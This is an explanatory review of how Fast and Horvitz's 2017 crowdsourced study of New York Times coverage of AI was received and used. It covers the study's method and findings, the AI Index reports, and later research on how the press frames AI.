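# Reception and influence of Fast and Horvitz's study of public perception of AI

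## What the 2017 study measured and how it was first received

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, examines how The New York Times wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) between 1986 and 2016. Fast and Horvitz paid people to rate several thousand paragraphs from the newspaper for optimism, pessimism and a list of particular hopes and fears, then traced the ratings across the thirty years. They posted the paper online in September 2016. It appeared in February 2017 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large academic conference on AI, in the track on human computation and crowdsourcing.

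AI research dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and public interest in it has risen and fallen since then. Periods of high expectation have ended in "AI winters", when promised machines failed to arrive and enthusiasm collapsed; one began in 1987. Fast and Horvitz wanted to know what the public had thought of AI over these years, partly because public worries can lead to regulation and partly because inflated hopes tend to end in disappointment. The opinion polls they could find on AI were recent, and none had followed opinion over time, so they used coverage in the New York Times as a proxy for the "public perception" in their title. This assumes that the Times covered AI much as the rest of the press did, and that press coverage moves with what people think.

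According to the dblp bibliography page *Ethan Fast*, Fast was then at Stanford University, working on software that finds patterns of behaviour and language in large bodies of text, and received a doctorate there in 2018. According to the AcademicInfluence.com profile *Eric Horvitz*, Horvitz was at Microsoft Research and has since become Microsoft's first Chief Scientific Officer.

### From three million articles to 8,000 paragraphs

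Fast and Horvitz began with every article the Times published from January 1986 to May or June 2016 (they give both as the last month), more than 3 million in total. They then split the text into paragraphs, because a rater who reads a whole article may miss a passing remark about AI, while a rater who sees only one sentence may not know what it refers to. In one of their examples, the first sentence praises AI's potential to benefit humanity, and the second warns that an association with weapons could set off a backlash against "its" advancement. A reader who saw only the second sentence could not tell that it was about AI.

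Paying people to read tens of millions of paragraphs was not feasible, so Fast and Horvitz kept only those containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They included "robot" to capture more paragraphs, since the raters would later remove irrelevant ones. More than 8,000 paragraphs remained.

The filter selects articles by vocabulary, so a story about speech recognition or a chess program enters the data only if its writer used one of the three terms. The count may rise because the Times wrote more about the technology or because its writers became more willing to call it AI. The study's count cannot distinguish between these explanations, though Fast and Horvitz acknowledge that the term has no precise definition and that experts and lay people understand it differently.

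The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three of them independently rated each paragraph, at 15 cents a task. The total cost was $3,825, which works out to 25,500 ratings of 8,500 paragraphs. Each worker scored the paragraph on two five-point scales, one for how closely it related to AI and one from pessimistic to optimistic about AI's future. The worker then marked whether each hope or concern on a fixed list was present.

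The hopes on the list were that AI would make work easier and improve education, transport, healthcare, decisions and entertainment. Two more speculative hopes were a "singularity" (a hypothetical burst of runaway technological growth) that benefits humanity and a beneficial merging of humans with machines. The concerns were loss of control, lost jobs, military uses, AI without ethical reasoning, lack of progress in the field, and harmful versions of the singularity and of merging. Loss of control meant that "humans lose control of powerful AI systems", as in the Skynet films or *Ex Machina*. The study also tracked AI in fiction.

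Fast and Horvitz drew up the list before anyone rated a paragraph, taking inspiration from two expert exercises: the Asilomar study of 2008–09, whose panel Horvitz co-chaired, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The list has no category for surveillance, which the paper gives as an example of pessimism, or for racial profiling by algorithms, which its introduction mentions, so the study could not measure whether either worry grew.

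Fast and Horvitz distinguish their pessimism-to-optimism scale from sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of texts by positive or negative wording, which in their view does not capture attitudes to the future. They averaged the ratings and classed an article as optimistic if the average was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below. An article with a single AI paragraph rated 3, 3 and 4 is therefore optimistic and counts the same as one rated 5, 5 and 5. The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI and 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. The second figure is decent for this kind of judgement but leaves a good deal of noise near the middle of the scale.

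### How many votes make a concern

Averaging did not suit the yes-or-no labels, so Fast and Horvitz needed a rule for whether one, two or all three workers had to say "yes" before a paragraph counted as expressing a concern. They tested the possible rules on the concern about military applications by reading every paragraph that at least one worker had marked with it and judging whether the label was right. From these judgments they calculated precision, the share of labelled paragraphs that express the concern, and recall, the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that the rule catches.

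The table shows their two measures for each rule and what those measures mean for 100 paragraphs that at least one worker had marked.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Paragraphs kept, of 100 | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 100 | about 81 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | about 48 | about 48 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | about 15 | about 15 |

Requiring a second vote removes all 19 mistakes but also about 33 correct paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz required only one vote. Many of the hopes and concerns they tracked were rare (loss of control had only 231 mentions in thirty years), and discarding two in every five correct paragraphs would have left them little to plot.

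The one-vote rule is a reasonable choice, but the test behind it is narrow. Fast and Horvitz checked it on only one of the seven concerns, military applications. That was probably one of the easier ones, since a reader can usually see whether a paragraph mentions weapons or soldiers. Fears of losing control and worries that machines lack ethics are more open to interpretation. If precision for loss of control were the same as for military applications, about 44 of its 231 mentions would be mistakes, but nobody knows whether it was. The recall figure is also weaker than it looks, because the test included only paragraphs that at least one worker had already marked. This guaranteed the one-vote rule a score of 1.00, since paragraphs that all three workers overlooked were left out. Fast and Horvitz call the figure a proxy for recall in the text and say in a footnote that it is higher than true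 recall.

False labels could create a false trend if the rate at which workers added them changed over time. At a steady rate, they would raise the figures for early years as much as those for later ones, making real growth look smaller than it was. The rate could change with the length of coverage, because one marked paragraph is enough for a whole article to count as expressing a concern. An article with ten paragraphs on AI gives workers ten times as many chances to mark one as an article with a single paragraph. If the Times moved from passing mentions of AI to long features about it, that alone would have made every hope and concern somewhat more common in the data.

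### The findings

Fast and Horvitz measured coverage as the share of Times articles each year that discussed AI. The share fell with the AI winter of 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. They say the cause of the rise is unclear, but note that it followed the revival of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and a front-page Times story about the Asilomar meeting, in which Horvitz had been involved.

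Optimistic articles in the Times outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout, by roughly two or three to one, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The paper's text and abstract describe coverage as more optimistic than pessimistic, but the caption of the graph that plots the two describes their levels as having "remained balanced". The caption probably refers to the ratio between them, which stayed about the same while both grew. Taken literally, it wrongly implies that the Times printed about as much pessimism as optimism.

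Mentions of loss of control showed one of the clearest increases, more than tripling as a share of articles about AI between the 1980s and the study's last years. But this increase is based on only 231 mentions, fewer than eight a year on average, and the data contain only four years of the 1980s. A few articles more or fewer in those years could change "more than triple" to "double" or "quadruple", so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

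Worry about jobs rose sharply in the later years, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Concern about machines without ethics also grew, though Fast and Horvitz attribute part of this to the same existential fears that drove concern about loss of control. They cite a 2015 article on why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried, in which the fear is that machines can make decisions but have no morality. The trends for ethics and loss of control are therefore not fully independent evidence. Hopes for healthcare and education increased over the period. Complaints about lack of progress peaked in 1988, and many of the recent articles with this label were about the failures of earlier decades.

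Specific fears could grow while the overall mood stayed favourable because an optimistic article still counted towards loss of control if one paragraph raised the possibility. Some hopes were also growing at the same time.

Fast and Horvitz also examined which of the subject keywords that the Times attaches to its articles were associated with AI in each period. Space weapons stood out in the late 1980s, chess in the late 1990s, search engines in the 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010. The researchers tried to extend the study back to 1956 but had too little material. The Times provides only short abstracts for the earlier decades, and just 40 of them mention AI, the first in 1977, while 247 mention robots.

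### The claim about the public

Early in the paper, Fast and Horvitz present the Times as "a proxy for public opinion and engagement" because "no other corpus extends so far into the past" as a record of what ordinary people think of AI. The length of the record is a reason to choose the Times over other bodies of text, but it doesn't show how closely the newspaper's content follows its readers' views, let alone the views of people who never read it. On that question, they offer a separate and smaller piece of evidence, a comparison with comments on Reddit.

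Elsewhere, Fast and Horvitz alternate between describing news coverage and describing public opinion. In the abstract, they say only that they analyze "views expressed" about AI in the Times, which the data can support. One of their four research questions is whether news articles have become more optimistic, and another is what "the public" was concerned about in the past, though they answer both with the same rated paragraphs. After describing a rise in worries about loss of control and ethics, they write that the trends suggest "an increase in public belief" that dangerous AI systems may soon be possible. This is the paper's strongest statement about what people think, and the evidence for it is news articles.

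### First reception

The technology website Singularity Hub covered the study in October 2016, before the conference. Fast, writing as unignorant (2017), presented it to general readers on 1 February 2017 in a post on the technology site HackerNoon, also titled *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Fast wrote that the share of Times articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009, and called the growth in fear of losing control perhaps the most surprising result. On the general mood, the post follows the caption rather than the text of the paper, describing optimism and pessimism as "more or less balanced over time" without mentioning the ratio of two or three to one. Its readers therefore got a different main finding from the one in the abstract.

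The post also goes further than the paper in drawing conclusions for policy. Fast says that experts had grown more sceptical about radical progress in the near term while the public had grown more concerned about it, and warns that this mismatch could lead to badly considered regulation of AI research. Fast is more sympathetic to worries about jobs and military uses, which the post suggests should perhaps shape policy more directly. The argument assumes that the newspaper's coverage reflects public opinion. If the Times was reporting the views of Musk, Hawking and a panel of computer scientists, then part of the supposed gap between experts and the public was a disagreement among prominent people.

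Researchers were citing the study within months. *Tweeting AI*, an April 2017 analysis of Twitter posts about AI, reported 65% more positive than negative emotion among its general group of users and described this as agreeing with Fast and Horvitz. The two studies share only a favourable overall tone, which they found in different populations and with different methods. *Tweeting AI* used LIWC, a program that gauges emotion from the words people use, and treated "positive" as a synonym for optimistic. Fast and Horvitz had used human raters because they thought that measures of positive and negative wording miss the difference between optimism and pessimism.

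Microsoft later released the data. Its page for Fast and Horvitz lists the download under 10 June 2021, while the download page, Microsoft's *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dates version 1.0 to 20 June 2023. The file is 1.8 megabytes, far too small to hold 3 million articles, so anyone who wanted to try a different filter would have to collect the newspaper's text again. But the release does include the ratings, which could be used to check, for instance, how the trend in loss of control changes under a two-vote rule. No published study appears to have done this or otherwise reused the data.

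The paper itself has been taken up much more widely. Rankless' *Ethan Fast*, a profile based on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, showed 253 citations for the conference version in May 2026 and another 11 for the preprint. That makes it Fast's most cited work, with about a third of all the citations in the profile. The real total is higher, because Rankless counts a citing paper only if it has been cited by other papers. The count also doesn't distinguish researchers who adopted the study's indicators from those who needed a reference for the remark that interest in AI is growing.

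## How the AI Index reports measured press coverage and public opinion

The AI Index is an annual report that gathers statistics on AI, such as the number of research papers published, the money invested in start-ups and the accuracy of the best systems. Its early editions also tracked how the press wrote about AI, and recent ones track what people think of it. The 2017 study's indicators would have suited the Index, because Fast and Horvitz hoped to apply them to new articles "in an ongoing effort to track public perception". They planned to train software on the crowd workers' ratings to label those articles automatically.

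The AI Index's first three editions relied on outside suppliers of news data, whose methods had little in common with the study's. By 2023, its chapter on public opinion opened with surveys. The pages on media sentiment in the 2018 edition and the chapter on public perception in the 2019 edition, where a citation of the study would fit best, do not contain one. A citation could still exist elsewhere, for instance in a technical appendix or in the 2017, 2021 or 2022 edition.

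*The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) was the first edition of the Index, which Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) now hosts. It included an "Expert Forum" of commentary from AI specialists to help interpret the data, whereas Fast and Horvitz's study had set out to trace the views of the public.

### A common origin

The Index and the study share a source in Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, or AI100, which regularly reviews the state and likely effects of AI. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Horvitz and his wife, Mary Horvitz, defined and endowed AI100. Its faculty director, Russ Altman, said the project needed "a more continuous set of collected metrics" to supplement its reviews, so AI100 provided the seed for the Index. In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) also thank Microsoft,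 Horvitz's employer, for some of the start-up money.

The study drew its list of hopes and concerns partly from AI100, so the people behind the Index could have got their interest in public attitudes from AI100 without reading the study. The shared term "engagement" is also misleading. Fast and Horvitz used it for the amount of AI coverage in the Times, which they treated as a sign of public interest, but Shoham and colleagues apply it to a broader range of activity that includes student enrolment and venture capital.

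Neither Fast nor Horvitz sat on the steering committee for the 2018 and 2019 editions of the AI Index. In 2018 the committee asked three AI researchers what the Index still lacked. Francesca Rossi wanted measures of common sense, dialogue and cooperation with humans, Rodney Brooks wanted figures on robots that contain some AI, and Toby Walsh wanted data on government spending and military use. None of them asked for a better measure of the public's hopes and fears, which Fast and Horvitz's study offered.

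### Positive and negative articles, 2017–2018

For its first two editions, the Index took its figures on press coverage from TrendKite, a company that used sentiment analysis to classify articles from many outlets as positive, negative or neutral. The chart in the 2018 edition covers popular media articles from 2013 to 2018 that contain the term "Artificial Intelligence". The share that TrendKite classified as positive rose from 12% in January 2016 to 30% in July 2016, then stayed near 30%.

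Shoham and colleagues put this under the headline "Articles on AI became 2.5x more positive from 2016 to 2018". The share of articles that were positive rose 2.5 times, from 12% to 30%, but this does not measure how positive each article was. The whole increase came in six months and was followed by two years with little change, although the headline suggests a steady rise. The sudden jump might reflect a real change in the news. It might also come from a change in the outlets that TrendKite followed or in how its software classified articles, which the percentages alone cannot rule out.

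The study is little help in deciding between these explanations because its data end in the middle of the jump and it groups articles by year. Fast and Horvitz also plotted optimistic articles as a share of everything the Times published, so their line rises when the newspaper writes more about AI, even if the mood stays the same. TrendKite's percentages, by contrast, are shares of AI articles only, so they are a better guide to whether the mix of coverage was changing.

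A more serious difference is in what "positive" means. Fast and Horvitz objected that sentiment analysis misses the difference between optimism and pessimism, and this objection applies to TrendKite's figures too. A story about a software company's record profits may be full of cheerful words but mention AI only once and take no view of where the technology is heading. A hopeful story about AI that detects cancer earlier has to use words like "cancer", "tumour" and "death", which a program may count as negative.

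If the objection is right, the TrendKite figures cannot confirm or contradict the study's finding that optimism prevailed. Both sources found more favourable than unfavourable coverage, but positive business news could produce that result in TrendKite's data whatever journalists thought about AI's future. TrendKite did cover more outlets, which avoided one of the study's main weaknesses, its reliance on the editors of a single newspaper.

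The Index placed the sentiment chart under "Public Interest", next to counts of how often politicians mentioned AI. The World Economic Forum (2017) went further in an article about the first edition, where it presented the media figures under the heading "How do we feel about AI?" and so equated the tone of news articles with public feeling. It reported that the media were "far more positive than negative", with a dip in positive articles in late 2016. Fast and Horvitz had also used news coverage to represent public opinion, but they called the newspaper a proxy and explained why they chose it.

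### Counting words in 65 languages, 2019

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) dropped TrendKite's chart from its treatment of public attitudes. Its new chapter is called "Public Perception", a phrase also used in the study's title, but much of it covers how often central banks, legislators and companies mentioned AI. For example, the share of company earnings calls that mentioned AI rose from 0.01% in 2010 to 0.42% in 2018. The chapter's data on ordinary people come mainly from Google searches.

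To measure press coverage, the Index used GDELT, which monitors online news around the world in 65 languages. It searched about two and a half years of news for articles containing "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning", then counted how many of these also contained words related to jobs, bias or autonomous weapons. The table lists these searches next to the study's closest categories.

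| Subject | What the study's workers looked for | Words in the 2019 search | Share of AI articles in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI displaces human jobs; separately, AI makes work easier | job, jobs, employment, unemployment | 17.7% |
| Bias | No category; the nearest is AI that lacks ethical reasoning | bias, biases, biased | 2.4% |
| Weapons | AI kills people or causes instability through military uses | killer robot(s), autonomous weapon(s) | 0.99% |
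| Loss of control | Humans lose control of powerful AI systems | No search | None |

The AI Index describes the 17.7% as articles "addressing AI's potential impact on jobs", but the search counted any article that contained one of the AI terms and the word "job" anywhere in the text. This would include an article about a company announcing new jobs in its AI laboratory, or one that mentioned AI and praised a minister for doing a good job. In Fast and Horvitz's study, workers looked for worry about jobs within paragraphs about AI, and marked it separately from hope that AI would make work easier. The GDELT figure of 17.7% counts the worry, the hope and the irrelevant mentions together.

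The search for weapons, by contrast, is too narrow. "Killer robot" and "autonomous weapon" are specialised phrases, and an article about armed drones or AI in missile defence could easily contain neither. Articles in the jobs group were about 18 times as common as those in the weapons group, but some of that gap exists because "job" is an ordinary word. The figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking the press's worries, let alone the public's.

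The 2019 figures also cannot show whether the fear of losing control of AI, the study's most striking result, kept spreading in the news after 2016, because they include no search for it. Such a search would have been hard to design because writers express the idea in so many ways, such as machines that "take over", "turn on us" or "can't be switched off". Human raters recognise all of these as the same worry, which is the main advantage of the study's method over a word search, though paying people to read would be hard to extend to news in 65 languages.

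The Index improved on the study's search terms for AI by adding "machine learning" and "deep learning". The study's three terms missed any story that called the technology only "machine learning". The 2019 chapter has evidence that such labels rise and fall in popularity. American searches for "cloud computing" emerged in 2008, "big data" began to take off in 2011, and "machine learning" and "data science" followed in 2013. In worldwide news after January 2017, "cloud computing" and "big data" declined while "machine learning" and "data science" became more common. The added terms make a count of articles less sensitive to such changes, though it would still miss articles that use only a newer label.

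Another chapter of the same edition, *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019), identified more than 3,600 news articles about AI ethics from around the world, published between mid-2018 and mid-2019. The main topics were ethical guidelines, data privacy, face recognition, biased algorithms and the role of large technology companies. None of these is among the seven concerns in Fast and Horvitz's study. The study's ethics category was about machines that lack moral reasoning, whereas most of these topics are about what companies and governments do with AI. Because the articles were selected for their connection with ethics, they cannot show how common such worries were in AI news generally. But they do suggest that the study's list, which relied on expert discussions from 2008 to 2014, would have missed much of the debate only two or three years after the study's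 data ended.

### Surveys, 2023–2026

By 2023 the Index was using other organisations' surveys, which asked people directly for their views. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* begins with survey data from around the world and from the United States, then turns to social media. The 2024 report drew on repeated global surveys by the polling company Ipsos, a University of Toronto survey about ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center data on American attitudes. The 2026 report also uses Ipsos data, comparing answers to the same questions in each year from 2022 to 2025.

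In 2024 Stanford HAI wrote that understanding public opinion is vital for anticipating AI's effects on society and how its adoption may differ between countries and groups. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives much the same reason for studying opinion. That reason would also justify tracking news coverage if coverage were a good guide to opinion, so it does not explain the change of method. The Index probably changed its method because better data had become available. Fast and Horvitz had found no polls that followed opinion over time, but once Ipsos was repeating its questions every year, the Index had much less need for a proxy for current opinion. The newspaper record is still hard to replace for the decades before such polls.

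Surveys can also separate the views of groups that a newspaper mixes together. The 2023 edition has a section on what researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, think about AI, and the 2025 edition has one on American policymakers. Surveying each group separately can test the claim in Fast's blog post that the views of experts and the public were diverging, which the Times articles could not do.

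The questions in the 2026 edition partly overlap with the study's indicators. Ipsos asked whether people agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, which is fairly close to the study's scale from pessimism to optimism. It also asked whether they trust AI not to discriminate and whether they trust other people not to, a comparison with no equivalent in the study. Another statement is that such products will "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years. People could agree with that whether they welcome the change or dread it, so it measures expected impact rather than optimism. Because these questions are about everyday products and services, they are a poor measure of whether people fear losing control of more powerful systems.

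## How later studies of AI in the news used and criticised the study

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) built on the study in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They called it "a notable exception" to the lack of data on AI in the news, and they began their own sample in January 2009 because Fast and Horvitz had dated the rise in coverage to that year. But they criticised it for lacking a theory of how news presents its subjects and for covering only one newspaper. They questioned its assumption that the Times covered AI much as other newspapers did, without which the proxy does not work.

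They meant framing theory. A frame is the perspective from which a story presents its subject, emphasising some aspects over others. Two articles on AI in schools share a topic, but one may follow a single pupil while the other discusses education policy. Fast and Horvitz's indicators record whether an article contains a hope or a concern, not how the article frames it. That limits what the study can describe, but it doesn't make the trends wrong. The objection about the single newspaper is more serious, because a trend peculiar to the Times would be little evidence of a trend in the press, let alone in public opinion.

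### Five newspapers, but mostly one

Chuan and colleagues searched articles published up to September 2018 in *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post* for "artificial intelligence". They drew 399 articles for a content analysis. Three graduate students coded each article using fixed categories of topics, risks, benefits and frames.

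They report 2,485 matching articles, 1,475 of them from the Times, but their counts for the five newspapers add up to only 2,211. The difference of 274 is exactly their count for the *Los Angeles Times*, so they may have counted that paper twice. The Times supplied 59% or 67% of the articles, depending on which total is right. It also dominates the sample of 399, because they sampled each newspaper in proportion to its output. The *New York Post*, with 14 articles, would have contributed two or three. The study was meant to look beyond the Times but took well over half its material from it, and Fast and Horvitz's workers had probably already rated passages from many of the older articles.

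The coders found at least one benefit of AI in 52.9% of articles and at least one risk in 47.6%. Even this small lead is doubtful, because a second breakdown lists 96 articles that mention only benefits, 89 only risks and 99 both, which gives 48.9% for benefits and 47.1% for risks. Fast and Horvitz had found two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one. The results do not directly contradict each other, because an article can mention job losses and still be hopeful overall. The studies also cover different periods. The yearly percentages imply that 332 of the 399 articles date from 2016 to 2018, mostly after Fast and Horvitz's data end, and negative articles became more common as coverage grew.

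### When coverage rose

Chuan and colleagues sampled each year in proportion to its coverage, so their sample roughly reflects how coverage grew. It contains 4 articles from 2009, 10 from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. Most of the growth must therefore have come after 2014. Because the sample starts in 2009, it cannot show whether that year was a turning point.

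Other researchers also found the rise, but they too put most of it later. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles from the Times, *The Guardian* and the technology sites *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Coverage nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles with AI as a main subject in the Times, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They found very few before 2016. The number peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Neither paper cites Fast and Horvitz, so neither was an attempt to confirm their result.

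Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, could better test the date because their articles, from the Times and *The Washington Post*, run from 1985 to 2020. They searched for "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence" and used topic modelling, which groups articles by the words they share. They describe a strong increase, starting in 2013, in articles on work, art and education.

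AI coverage may still have begun to rise in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz counted any article with a relevant paragraph, so they could have picked up more passing mentions years before AI became the main subject of many stories. But 2009 is a better date for the first signs of the rise than for the surge.

Fast and Horvitz noted two developments before the rise in AI coverage, the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the Asilomar meeting. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) mention only the first. They write that the increase "could be linked to" it, a slightly stronger claim than the original remark that one followed the other. They leave out the Asilomar story, which may have led editors to commission more coverage. The later surge fits the neural-network explanation better than it fits a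 single story from 2009, though nobody has tested either.

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) cites the study for a rise in coverage that began in 2009, "at least in the US". The study's evidence for the United States came from one newspaper, so this citation makes the kind of generalisation that Chuan and colleagues had questioned.

### Whether other newspapers were as optimistic

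The table compares the five studies that come closest to testing the optimistic balance. They measured different things, so the values in the last column are not all on the same scale.

| Study | Outlets and period | Share from the Times | Cites Fast and Horvitz | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, 2009–2018 | 59% or 67% | Yes | Benefits slightly more common than risks |
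| Cools and colleagues | Two US newspapers, 1985–2020 | Not given | Yes | Positive overall, but negative until the late 1990s |
| Nguyen and Hekman | Two newspapers and two technology sites, 2010–2021 | 15% | No | More critical over time |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–2022 | None | Yes | Positive when people coded, more negative when software did |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, 2021–2022 | 29% | No | Benefits dominate in 46% of articles, costs in 37% |

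Cools and colleagues say their conclusion is similar to Fast and Horvitz's. They read 1,039 articles and identified ten frames, from "Gate to heaven", in which AI solves humanity's problems, to "Frankenstein monster", in which it threatens humanity. The utopian frames were more prominent overall. Yet they also write that coverage was more dystopian from 1985 until the end of the 1990s, whereas Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout. Cools and colleagues' search for "automation" may explain the difference, since it would bring in stories about factory jobs that never mention AI.

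Cools and colleagues also cite the study loosely in places. They cite it for the claim that a dystopian narrative prevailed during the AI winter of the 1980s and early 1990s, but the study did not find this. They also cite it for the claim that AI and automation entered the news in the 1930s and 1940s, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. They give racial profiling as an example of the negative consequences that the study found in recent coverage, although it had no category for racial profiling.

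Comparisons between outlets suggest that the Times is less positive about AI than the others, which makes it less likely that the optimism the study found was peculiar to that newspaper. In Nguyen and Hekman's data, the Times had the most negative wording of the four outlets, with an average score of −0.15 against 0.32 for *Gizmodo*, though articles within each outlet varied far more than that. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that left-leaning newspapers may be more critical of technology companies, and warn against treating the Times and *The Guardian* as fully representative of the mainstream press.

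Research on political leaning supports them. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with political ideology* (2023) describes an analysis of more than 7,500 articles from liberal-leaning outlets, including the Times, and more conservative ones, including *The Wall Street Journal*. Vicsek and colleagues, citing the published version by Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, report that the left-leaning outlets were more critical of AI. Their own results show the same pattern. Benefits dominated in 58% of *Wall Street Journal* articles and costs in 27%, while in the Times costs dominated in 43% and benefits in 38%.

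That last result seems to contradict the study, but the difference is only 26 articles to 23. The most common "cost" was also that AI products did not work well enough, which implies little about the technology's future. When writers in the three newspapers compared the present with the future, they mostly expected improvement. A reporter can find today's chatbots clumsy and still expect great things of them. Fast and Horvitz's scale measured views of AI's future, so it could rate such an article as optimistic.

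These comparisons make it less likely that the choice of the Times explains why the study found more optimism than pessimism, but they cover only the years since 2010. They also raise a problem for the study's other main result, the growth in worries about loss of control. A newspaper that is more critical than its rivals may also give more space to fears, so those worries could have grown faster in the Times than in the press as a whole.

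Zai and colleagues offer the most independent check, because they left the Times out. They chose one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders read the articles and found that favourable positions clearly predominated in the two most relevant frames, progress and economic consequences. When the researchers analysed the same coverage with software, they found more unfavourable positions than favourable ones in both frames. They attribute the difference to the software relying on combinations of words without their context. This supports Fast and Horvitz's decision to pay human raters and is a reason to be cautious with the studies that rely on automatic sentiment analysis.

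Zai and colleagues also list the study among those that found mainly economic and social-progress frames, although it did not code frames.

### The complaint of negative bias

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that computer scientists and technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Garvey and Maskal examined this supposed bias in 2020. *Landscape of Large Language Models in Global English News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises their results as showing that most AI news between 1956 and 2018 was positive, in sources that included the Times, the Associated Press and Reuters. This extends Fast and Horvitz's finding of a favourable balance to news agencies and to the three decades before their study begins, although the Times is again among the sources.

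Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 English-language articles about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, from 703 outlets between 2018 and 2023. Their software rated the coverage as mostly neutral to positive, though articles on regulation and security were less positive. They say this is similar to the optimism Fast and Horvitz found. But 3,076 of the articles, about one in eight, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute company press releases. Companies describe their own products favourably in press releases, so some of this optimism is advertising.

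More recent headlines have also been positive more often than negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint on 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, classifies 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. This ratio of more than three to one looks similar to Fast and Horvitz's, but over three-quarters of the headlines were neutral. The evidence is fairly strong that the press has not been predominantly hostile to AI, but weaker that optimism has exceeded pessimism by as much as Fast and Horvitz reported.

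### The case for using the Times

The best defence of using the Times comes from Cools and colleagues, who also used *The Washington Post*. They say they chose these two newspapers because no other news outlets had digitised every article from the period and opened the archive to researchers. Fast and Horvitz gave much the same reason for using the Times. This explains why studies in this area keep using the Times, but a study that relies on it alone still covers only one newspaper.

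Their second argument is that the two newspapers are central to "intermedia agenda-setting", the process by which some news outlets affect what others cover. If other editors follow the Times, its coverage may show what the rest of the press will soon discuss. Cools and colleagues take this from earlier research on the news in general and do not trace any AI story from the Times to another outlet. The argument also applies better to the amount of coverage than to its tone, because *The Wall Street Journal* may pick up a subject from the Times and treat it quite differently, as the figures for benefits and costs suggest.

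Cools and colleagues found few differences between their two newspapers, which is some evidence that the Times can represent similar publications. They acknowledge that they included no popular or commercial newspapers.

### Loss of control in later coverage

None of these studies repeated Fast and Horvitz's measure of loss of control, and their nearest categories are poor substitutes for it. The "Frankenstein monster" frame in Cools and colleagues covers the loss of human control, but their example is a machine that takes over jobs, which Fast and Horvitz counted separately. Nguyen and Hekman searched for four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. More than half of their articles mention at least one, but an article about machines escaping human control would count only if it also mentioned one of the four. Xian and colleagues wrote in 2024 that worries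 about loss of control have grown "in recent years", but they cite Fast and Horvitz, whose data end in 2016.

The available figures suggest that such fears were a small part of AI news before ChatGPT. Chuan and colleagues classed "threat" as the main topic of 34 of their 399 articles, and the topic peaked in 2018. They also scored how specifically each article discussed a risk. Articles on misuse, job losses or privacy tended to give details, while those on threats to human existence or a "runaway train" stayed vague. Vicsek and colleagues found unforeseen or runaway risks in 9% of their 208 articles from 2021–22 and a threat to humanity's existence in only a few. The word "superintelligence" rarely appeared, usually in articles that criticised the idea as unrealistic.

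These fears are not part of everyday AI news, and it is often an event or a well-known person that brings them in. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples of loss of control is a 2009 Times article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research. The article appears to describe the Asilomar meeting. If so, Horvitz helped to create some of the coverage that the study later measured. In June 2022, in a piece about whether a Google AI system was alive, a *Washington Post* columnist warned that humans might have created "something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues quote the warning as a rare example of catastrophic language in their sample.

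Tone also varied with the choice of sources. In the same sample, benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, but in 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The quotations may not have caused this difference, because reporters may also choose sources to suit the story. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of Times articles on AI from early 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry.

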